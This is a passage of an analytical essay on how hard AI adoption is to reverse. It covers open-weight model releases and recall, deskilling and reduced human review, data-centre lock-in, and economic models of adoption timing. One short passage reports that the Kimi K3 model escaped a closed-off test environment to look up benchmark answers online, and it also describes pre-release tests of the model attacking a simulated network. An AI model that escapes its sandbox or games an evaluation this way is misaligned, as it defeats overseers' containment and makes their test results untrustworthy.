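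The exam formula was at least as deeply embedded in official plans as the other two, since universities were about to admit students using its grades. Officials dropped it quickly because hundreds of thousands of pupils saw their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had predicted. Robodebt's victims received their letters separately, often could not find old payslips to prove the government wrong, and had little money for lawyers. Most of the difference was therefore in how long people took to expose the mistake and force officials to admit it.

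Going back was possible in all three cases because people could still do the work without the software. Teachers knew their pupils, and officials had checked benefit claims by hand for decades. An agency that adopted a language model for such work and dismissed its experienced staff might not be able to go back.

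## AI models released for anyone to download

OpenAI and Anthropic could withdraw GPT-4o and Fable 5 because the models ran on computers the companies controlled. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in this way, because its developer publishes the trained weights and anyone can download, copy and run them. Lead dust and escaped CFCs cannot be recovered either, but they built up over decades, whereas the developer of an open-weight model gives up control on a single day that it chooses.

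### Why nobody can recall a copy

A model's weights are stored in ordinary computer files. Someone who has the files and enough computing power can run the model without contacting the developer. The developer cannot count the copies, update them or shut them down. A government can ban sharing the files, but to get rid of the model it would have to find every copy, including those on offline disks and in other countries.

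Even excellent enforcement would probably fail to delete every copy of a released model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand people have copies and the authorities have a 99 percent chance of finding and deleting each one. Their chance of deleting all of them is about 1 in 23,000, and anyone with a surviving copy can make a thousand more.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the files to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and people began passing them directly from computer to computer. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, and GitHub, where programmers share code, removed a popular tool for downloading the files. The requests could not remove the copies people already had. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest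 version on laptops. More than three years later, the slides for Nathan Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) still linked to a copy of the largest version, under an account name that isn't Meta's.

The leak caused no known disaster, and in July 2023 Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2. The episode is good evidence that a company cannot recall leaked weights, but not that LLaMA was dangerous.

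Anyone who downloads a model also needs hardware that can run it. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). At two bytes each, the weights would fill the memory of 40 chips with 140 gigabytes each. Renting those chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $88,000 a month, or about $22,000 if the weights were compressed to a quarter of their size. Most people who use such a model therefore rent access from a hosting company, and governments can regulate hosting companies and chip sales. Such regulation would limit how many people use a dangerous model, but a rich criminal group or a foreign state could still run its own copy.

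### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, on 23 October 2026 and offered it through its own apps and API the same day. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company promised to publish the full weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that it posted them by that date on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

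For those 12 days Moonshot could still have changed or withdrawn the model. American and British government evaluators had used the same kind of interval to test Kimi K3 before its release. They had K3 attack a simulated corporate network, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reports. Moonshot published the weights afterwards.

Another problem with K3 emerged after its weights were public. In August, it escaped from a closed-off test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot could train a better successor but could not correct the copies of K3 that people had downloaded.

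Moonshot took its main precaution with K3.1 Pro during training. Maier reports that the company saw the model get steadily better at exploiting software flaws as it trained, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then measured the effect with an in-house test that gives a model three attempts to take control of a program through a recently disclosed flaw.

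The released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the removal and 33.3 percent for K3. The removal doubled the model's failures but reversed only 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points gained from the new training, or about a sixth. Much of what makes a model good at programming probably also makes it good at finding flaws in programs.

Other dangerous skills may be easier to separate. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by Thinking Machines, an American AI company that publishes its models, suggests that some dangerous knowledge in biology depends on particular documents about methods and results, which a developer could leave out of training. Early experiments support this, though a capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge.

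Moonshot defended the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with models that people could already use. It said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By its account, K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been available to the public for at least three months. But the providers of those models can monitor and block their users, so a published model of equal ability is riskier. Moonshot's standard also allows it to publish more capable models whenever a closed model improves, no matter how dangerous the new ability is.

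### Why precautions have to come first

Monitoring, filters and bans on abusive users work only while the developer controls access to the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently lose these options once they publish a model, and that users can remove the safeguards trained into it. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 covered every user, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version, and anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

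Some developers test how dangerous a model could be made before they release it. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. These versions still performed worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Thinking Machines trained versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, and found them no more dangerous than the open-weight models already available.

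Judging a new model against existing open-weight models can lower the standard over time, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each release is allowed to exceed the most dangerous existing open-weight model by 5 points on some scale, the most dangerous model could score 50 points higher after ten releases, even though every release passed the test. No later decision can lower the baseline, because the old models remain available. OpenAI acknowledged that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology. Thinking Machines calls a finding of no new danger "important but not sufficient".

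The tests also cover only harms that somebody has thought to look for. If they miss one, few decisions the developer could have made are harder to correct than publishing the weights. People can still make corrections outside the model, such as fixing the software it might attack.

### What openness is good for

Open weights protect users from the kind of loss GPT-4o's users suffered, because no provider can change or withdraw their copy. AISI adds that people can run such a model without sending data to its developer and can adapt it to their own work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. Researchers also need weights for some safety work. According to Thinking Machines, researchers had to study open weights directly to learn how shallow models' trained refusals are.

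Supporters make a similar argument about security. When Anthropic gave Mythos, a model capable of hacking, only to selected organisations in April 2026, some experts replied that the world would be safer if every defender had it (Fortune, 2026). Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, pointing out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

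In early October 2026, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had accidentally become open-weight in April. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that Lambert considered about as capable, had by then been public for over a month without obvious disaster. Later that month, there was a wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks that people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. The wave is weak evidence against open weights in particular, because people also find flaws with closed models, and many look for flaws in order to fix them. The few quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release were also only weak evidence of safety.

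Another reassurance is that people abandon old models as better ones appear. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that caused a sensation in January 2025, for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but users' dependence on GPT-4o also faded quickly.

The danger of misuse remains after people stop depending on a model, because criminals can still use it. The models that replace it are usually more capable, as the hacking scores of K3 and K3.1 Pro illustrate. But an old model becomes less dangerous as people improve their defences. If software companies fix the flaws it can find, it becomes less useful for hacking, at least against organisations that install the fixes. Defences against biological misuse are likely to improve more slowly.

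### How long closed models stay ahead

As long as only closed models have reached a given level of ability, outsiders can observe how they behave and providers can still withdraw them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated how long this period lasts. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a combined index of benchmarks to when the open model's weights became public. The lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1.

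The lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Ergo's longer lag doesn't give anyone extra time, because people in any country can download Kimi.

The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The lag has been longer in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with closed models from March and April. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The comparison also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI earlier found that GLM-5.2 trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from most of 2025.

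| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, at release | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | The best at each time | General | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka counts only models that the public could use. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would give their own staff longer to study them.

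Some problems become noticeable within a few months. The dispute over Fable 5's safeguards began within three days of its release. Other harms take much longer to appear. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, published on 23 July 2024, 71 days behind the closed models, and OpenAI had released GPT-4o exactly 71 days earlier. The first lawsuit blaming GPT-4o for a suicide came in August 2025, when Llama's weights had been public for more than a year. Llama matched GPT-4o's scores but not necessarily its warmth, so it may not have affected people in the same way. Watching a closed model may therefore reveal little about how an open-weight model with equal scores will affect its users.

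### Proposals that use the interval

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that open-weight models are already very useful for some kinds of attack, so withholding closed models can no longer keep such abilities from criminals. If so, the lag gives defenders only a temporary advantage.

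Thinking Machines proposes releasing a model in stages. A developer would first let a limited group use the model on the developer's own computers, so that defenders could look for weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then adapt the model, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internal workings. The public would get monitored access next, and the developer would release the weights last, if at all. Until it released the weights, the developer could revoke access.

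Releasing a model in stages would restore some of the corrigibility lost through immediate publication, though only until the final stage. Thinking Machines has not yet specified what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would stop a release. It also wants the stages to move quickly, so that defenders are not learning from an outdated model. Moving quickly leaves less time for slow harms to appear, but if a developer waits, a competitor may publish a similar model first.

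Moonshot's comparison with closed models at least three months old is the closest thing to a working rule based on the lag, but the company applies it to itself. Governments have taken other approaches. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models does not cover open-weight ones, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. Such a rule could keep a model's weights in the country only if it took effect before the developer put them online.

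## AI in routine work and the loss of the means to do without it

An organisation that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer does, but it can still lose the ability to work without AI. People may lose skills they no longer practise. Employers may stop training the beginners who would have replaced today's experts. An organisation may take on so much work that only AI can keep up with it. Companies that have spent heavily on data centres also need customers to keep using them. All of this began recently, and the best evidence so far comes from medicine and programming.

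### Do people lose the skill?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The clinics switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the same 19 doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards.

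The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. A heavier workload is harder to rule out. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Poland had suspended its screening programme, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that there was no significant fall in the number of advanced adenomas found, which are the more dangerous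 kind.

A less discussed figure also suggests another cause. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, below the 28.4 percent they found before they had it. If they had merely become careless when the AI was off, they should have done at least as well with it on as they had before. Either the AI helped very little or something else had lowered detection in all examinations. The difference could also be due to chance.

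*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

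| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the start. The less experienced doctors had gained well over a year of practice by then, which might have hidden any loss of skill. The AI had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it.

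Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade after doctors stop using AI. In Collingridge's terms, a loss that doctors recover from in a few weeks adds much less to the response time than one that takes years to reverse.

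Experiments outside medicine mostly find that people do worse immediately after losing AI help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading test with 168 participants, about half of whom had AI help at first. Everyone answered the last three questions alone. Participants who had had help solved 76 percent of these, compared with 89 percent for the others, and also skipped more questions. They had probably become less willing to make an effort, since people don't forget how to read after brief assistance.

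*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, while people who had not asked solved 3.86. Participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may exist only because weaker solvers asked more often.

Some people who use AI may never learn to do the work without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library. An employer could easily miss this, having no earlier and better performance to compare it with. The same review cites a study that detected no later loss of skill. It also cites a school mathematics trial in which unrestricted AI left pupils worse at working alone, but a more structured AI tutor largely avoided the harm. The effect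 on skill seems to depend as much on how people use AI as on whether they use it.

### Fewer beginners

Experienced workers who have let a skill slip can practise it again, but if employers have stopped hiring beginners, there may be too few experienced workers left. The damage would take years to show. Suppose a firm has 100 experts, and each year 8 leave and are replaced by 8 people who have finished five years of training. If the firm stops hiring trainees today, it will still have 100 experts in five years, because the people already in training will replace those who leave. After eight years it will have 76. If it then notices the problem and starts hiring again at the old rate, the number will fall to 36 before the first new recruits are ready.

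The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from growth between 2005 and 2019, a shortfall of about 4.5 percent (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from employers not hiring people, rather than from layoffs.

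The researchers name AI as only one possible cause. Higher interest rates may have discouraged hiring, and many firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. These explanations better fit the timing of at least the early part of the decline, because ChatGPT was five months old in April 2023 and few firms could have handed much office work to it by then.

The figures on entry-level jobs point more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while the share in the whole economy hardly changed. The fall is small. A share of 20 percent, for example, would have dropped to between 18.4 and 19.4 percent. Technology firms also use AI heavily and hired heavily during the pandemic, so the comparison does not separate the effect of AI from that of the earlier hiring. The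 report's subtitle, as the Burning Glass Institute gives it, makes the stronger claim that AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers while opening new routes between jobs.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) reached a different result. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. In the occupations that used Claude most, real wage growth declined by 6.7 percent after 2023, but they detected no effect on employment. If that is right, most of the people who could do the work without AI still had their jobs in 2025. However, a count of all workers in an occupation could hide a fall in the number of beginners, who matter most for future skills.

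### More work than people can check

Programming provides the clearest example of an organisation growing beyond what its staff could handle without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests per programmer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally checks before it becomes part of the product.

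The 802 programmers in the company's records reached the target after ten months. Active programmers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The typical change nearly doubled in size, so the gain did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces, and longer working time explains at most a fifth of it. Because other things also changed at the company, He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI itself multiplied output by about 1.5 rather than 2. By the end, the company attributed roughly 90 percent of its code changes to AI.

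The company's output of changes more than tripled, but the number of human reviewers grew by only half. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The table applies the percentages from He and colleagues to a company that started with 100 changes.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
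| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Human reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The reviewers commented on more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes went without human review.

The share of changes that programmers later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses faults that take longer to appear. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case because it paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects.

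*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a wider survey, found a weaker pattern in the code of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Humans typically reviewed about 80 percent of the changes without traces of AI and a smaller share of those with them. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active accounts may have produced it. Among the contributors whom the study calls "fleet operators", human review fell below 30 percent. Their rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such AI tools were in use, so AI cannot explain the whole difference between them and other contributors.

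If the company that He and colleagues studied gave up AI and its programmers returned to their old pace, output would fall by about half. The company operated at that pace in early 2025, so the drop would hurt but would hardly ruin it. However, its code had grown from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026, and giving up AI would not shrink it. The programmers would have to maintain a good deal of code that no colleague had written and that some colleagues had approved without comment. This may be less difficult than expected, since He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which code written with AI was no harder for other programmers to develop further.

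### Cheap to switch, expensive to stop

The same company changed its main AI tool easily. Its programmers were using Cursor in early 2025, adopted Anthropic's Claude Code that summer, and stopped using Cursor altogether in February 2026. Over the same months, AI went from writing few of the company's code changes to writing most of them. The company therefore became more dependent on AI even though it had dropped its original supplier. This is one company with an unlimited budget, so its experience doesn't show how easily others could switch, particularly those that need security approval for each new product, like the American military.

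Falling prices can widen the difference in cost between changing suppliers and giving up AI. In an invented example, an office has 50 people who each cost $6,000 a month and handle 20 cases in that time without AI. With AI, each person handles 60. Later the price of AI falls, so the office uses more of it and each person handles 200.

| | Before AI | With AI | After the price falls |
|---|---|---|---|
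| Cases a month | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| One-off cost of changing supplier | None | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Extra staff needed to do the same work without AI | 0 | 100 | 450 |
| Their monthly pay | $0 | $600,000 | $2.7 million |

Changing suppliers becomes cheaper because the office can test a new model on thousands of old cases for very little, or keep a second supplier ready. Giving up AI becomes more expensive because the office has taken on work it could never have afforded to pay people to do. Someone who looked only at how freely customers can change suppliers might miss their growing dependence on AI itself.

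The office could, however, turn the extra cases away instead of hiring 450 people. If they were worth doing only because AI made them cheap, dropping them would do little harm, and the table exaggerates the office's dependence. The extra volume becomes entrenched when other people plan around it, for instance when a court sets shorter deadlines because lawyers can now meet them. This is Collingridge's interdependence, and it can occur even if no worker has lost any skill.

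### Data centres that need customers

Collingridge's signs of an inflexible technology included large units, a high share of capital in the cost and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Large data centres for AI have all three. Suppose one costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, and its owner expects $3 billion a year in revenue. If it brings in only $1.5 billion, building it was a mistake, but closing it would cost the owner $500 million a year. The owner will keep it open and cut prices to keep it in use. Cheap computing then attracts more use, which makes the original forecast look better than it was, much as surplus electricity did in Collingridge's hedging circle.

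*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a review for the German Informatics Society, lists path dependence as one way AI could indirectly harm the environment. Schön and colleagues expect most of the harm to come from building AI into other social, economic and physical systems, and less from the electricity and water it uses. They cite a McKinsey forecast that world demand for data centre capacity will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030, with AI accounting for about 70 percent of that demand. They acknowledge that indirect risks are hard to quantify, and their review is based on published work and six interviews, not on measurements of lock-in.

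AI's supply chain runs back through chip factories to raw materials, and a few models dominate the field. A customer who switches models may still rely on the same chips and electricity supply, so competition between models protects customers less than it seems to.

In one respect, data centres are more flexible than the nuclear plants that worried Collingridge. Their chips become outdated within several years, so the owners have to decide repeatedly whether to buy new ones. The buildings and power lines last much longer, but they could be used for other computing. The investment therefore gives powerful companies a strong interest in keeping AI in use for some years, but it does not make stopping physically difficult.

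### What happens when AI is missing

Few events have tested whether people can work without AI. ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy for four weeks in the spring of 2023, after a regulator objected to it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compared programmers there with programmers in Austria, France and Spain in the week before the ban and the week after it began. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), the study found that losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output, and that less experienced programmers did better. The result is a useful baseline for 2023 but weak evidence about 2026, because ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began and hardly anyone had had time to forget how to work without it.

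Outages provide a more recent, rough test of whether people can work without AI. On 3 September 2026, Lyon (2026) reported in *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* that users were complaining that they could not get Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok to work. If all four were down together, customers who had planned to switch between them in an emergency could not have done so. Lyon relied partly on users' posts, and the report does not measure how much work stopped. An outage of a few hours also reveals little about whether people have lost the skills to work without AI, because most can wait until the service returns.

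Some companies that replaced staff with AI, or planned to, have changed course. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people again. That August, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 job cuts planned after it introduced an automated voice system. Both companies acted while experienced staff were still easy to find, and the work was of a kind that people can learn fairly quickly. Klarna also kept its AI assistant, so it reduced its dependence on AI but did not have to do without it entirely.

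### Signs that adoption is still shallow

People cannot become deeply dependent on AI where it makes little difference to their work, and in many places it still makes little difference. Even at the company that He and colleagues studied, the order to use AI had almost no immediate effect. A programmer's output rose by about 12 percent at first use of the tools, and doubled only after about nine months. In software projects begun before 2022, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Of the 564 programmers whom He and colleagues could follow for at least three months, 113 never used either of the company's two main tools. Across the 224 organisations in *Comprehension Audits*, only 17 percent of changes carried traces of AI by the end of the period, though the true share would be higher if some AI use left no trace.

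He and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey in which more than 70 percent of programmers said they used AI every day. A person can use AI daily and still be able to do the job alone, so daily use does not amount to dependence. Dependence can also exist where average use is low, because one department may have lost the means to work without AI while the rest of the organisation barely uses it.

### How to measure it

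The most direct measure of entrenchment would be how long an organisation takes to restore its work to an acceptable standard after AI is switched off, which is close to Collingridge's response time. A hospital or tax office could switch off AI in one department for a week and record how much work it turned away, how many more mistakes it made and how many extra people it needed. If such a department recovered in two days one year, two weeks the next and three months the year after, entrenchment would be growing, even if the department never changed its software. Employers could also track how many people they are training, how much work no human has examined, and how the cost of giving up AI compares with the cost of changing suppliers.

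A drill would show the size of the problem but not its cause. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) warns that real disruptions cannot show the cause either, because an unusually difficult task may both disrupt a system and make people perform badly. It proposes giving teams an AI checking tool in random order and regularly testing how well they work without it. Every team would eventually get the tool, but at any moment some would have used it for longer than others. Researchers could therefore separate its effect from changes that affected everyone, which the Polish study could not do.

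The same proposal includes assigning some teams at random to extra training. If those teams kept their skills while the others lost them, an employer would know roughly what it costs to remain able to work without AI, and could compare that with the cost of finding out too late that the skills were gone.

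## The dispute over when to act on AI

Governments now discuss a version of Collingridge's dilemma called the "evidence dilemma." After a 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, England, they asked for a regular scientific review, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The first review, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), described the dilemma policymakers face. Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and a sudden leap in what AI can do might make it impossible to reduce the harm.

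The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes the danger of acting early in stronger terms, warning that policymakers who do so may entrench measures that don't work. Collingridge worried mainly about entrenched technologies, and the report adds a concern about entrenched rules. The danger of waiting is also broader than he described, because even a hosted model that is easy to switch off could do serious damage before anyone noticed.

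Evidence about AI arrives slowly, partly because tests before release miss many problems. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as before on standard tests. Developers also keep much of what they know private. Major laws usually take years to pass, while the best models improve from month to month. Some rules, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and the rules do not count that computation.

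*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quoted the evidence dilemma in its advice on state policy. The phrase does not specify how much evidence is enough. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a very high standard leads governments to neglect some risks entirely. They point out that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s also called for more evidence, and that this delayed regulation. They think the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce the evidence. They list 15 ways to do so and find that seven governments, including those of the United States, China and the European Union, could do more.

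This is a good answer to part of the dilemma, because a duty to report accidents is a fairly light burden if the danger turns out to be imaginary. The committee that approved leaded gasoline in 1926 asked for continued research for the same reason, but the government never paid for it. Casper and colleagues' proposal does not settle how widely people should use AI while the evidence is coming in, and two economic models lead to different conclusions about that.

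### If time reveals the harm

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman imagine an economy in which each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may prove harmful, which they call a disaster, and it does more damage the more capable it has become. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. They give the use of language models in secondary schools as an example of something that might be impossible to reverse.

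Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In their numerical example, the chance is 20 percent at first, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years the chance has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. A sector should switch once

extra output now > μ × λ × η × lasting loss

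Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The lasting loss includes the future damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. As μ falls and the new technology improves, more sectors pass the test, starting with those where the new technology could do the least harm.

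The resulting adoption is slow at first and then speeds up. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the sectors could not switch back and that the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. If the old technology's output grows by 2 percent a year and the new one's by 2.6 percent, every sector should have switched after about 40 years. If the new one's output grows by 3.8 percent a year, this takes almost 60 years.

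Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Its potential damage grows as fast as its benefits. And when output is growing quickly, society loses relatively little by starting a few years later, while the damage from an irreversible mistake grows every year.

However, the 60-year figure depends heavily on how close the assumed growth rate of damage is to the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 percent a year, so damage that grows by 2.6 percent a year has a total present value of about 71 times the first year's damage. At 3.8 percent growth, the multiple is 500. The direction of the result also depends on the damage being larger than the benefit. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

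Private firms in this model would switch too early because they bear only part of the damage, and they might also switch in the wrong order. Disinformation on social media, for example, could be very harmful to democracy and still profitable for the platforms. A single tax on AI use would delay adoption in every sector but could not change the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions and that the values of the key parameters are very uncertain.

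### If only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about a technology's danger over time, no matter how few people use it. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it works for many of AI's effects. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harms by using AI, and that greater use in one period makes them more likely to know the truth by the next.

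Under that assumption, it can make sense to adopt a technology even when its expected harm seems to outweigh its expected benefit. Suppose AI can be used for two periods, and in each it gives a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 30 if it is harmful. Without learning, it is worth using only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If one period of full use reveals whether it is safe and people can then stop without further loss, it is worth using at any chance below 40 percent, because they would suffer the loss for at most one period but could keep the benefit for both.

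Gans compares each kind of learning with a world without learning. An optimist here is someone who, on present evidence, expects more benefit than harm.

| | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Use reveals harm | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| Research reveals harm | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

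The pessimists in the top right corner adopt a little AI to find out whether they are wrong, even though they cannot reverse that adoption. The optimists hold back for the same reason as Acemoglu and Lensman's planner.

Gans has a good argument for learning through use. A laboratory test can show what a product does to one person, but not what happens when everyone adjusts to it. For instance, generative AI may at first discourage pupils by making schoolwork harder to assess, but later help them through new ways of learning. A short trial would show only the first effect. Experiments on social media ranking had the same limitation.

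This also weakens the case for a pause. In March 2023 more than a thousand researchers and executives, including Acemoglu, signed a letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. No discernible pause followed, according to Business & Finance. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, summarises Gans's view that a pause is worthwhile only if people can learn about the harms during it.

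Gans's model fits ordinary harms better than catastrophic ones, which he mostly leaves aside. It also assumes that more use makes harm easier to detect. More use of leaded gasoline made its harm harder to detect, because the lead contaminated the comparison groups.

### Starting small

An example with invented numbers combines the two models. A society has two periods in which to use an AI system, and the chance that the system is harmful is 0.2. Full use yields 10 per period if the system is safe and −30 if it is harmful, while limited use yields 4 or −12.

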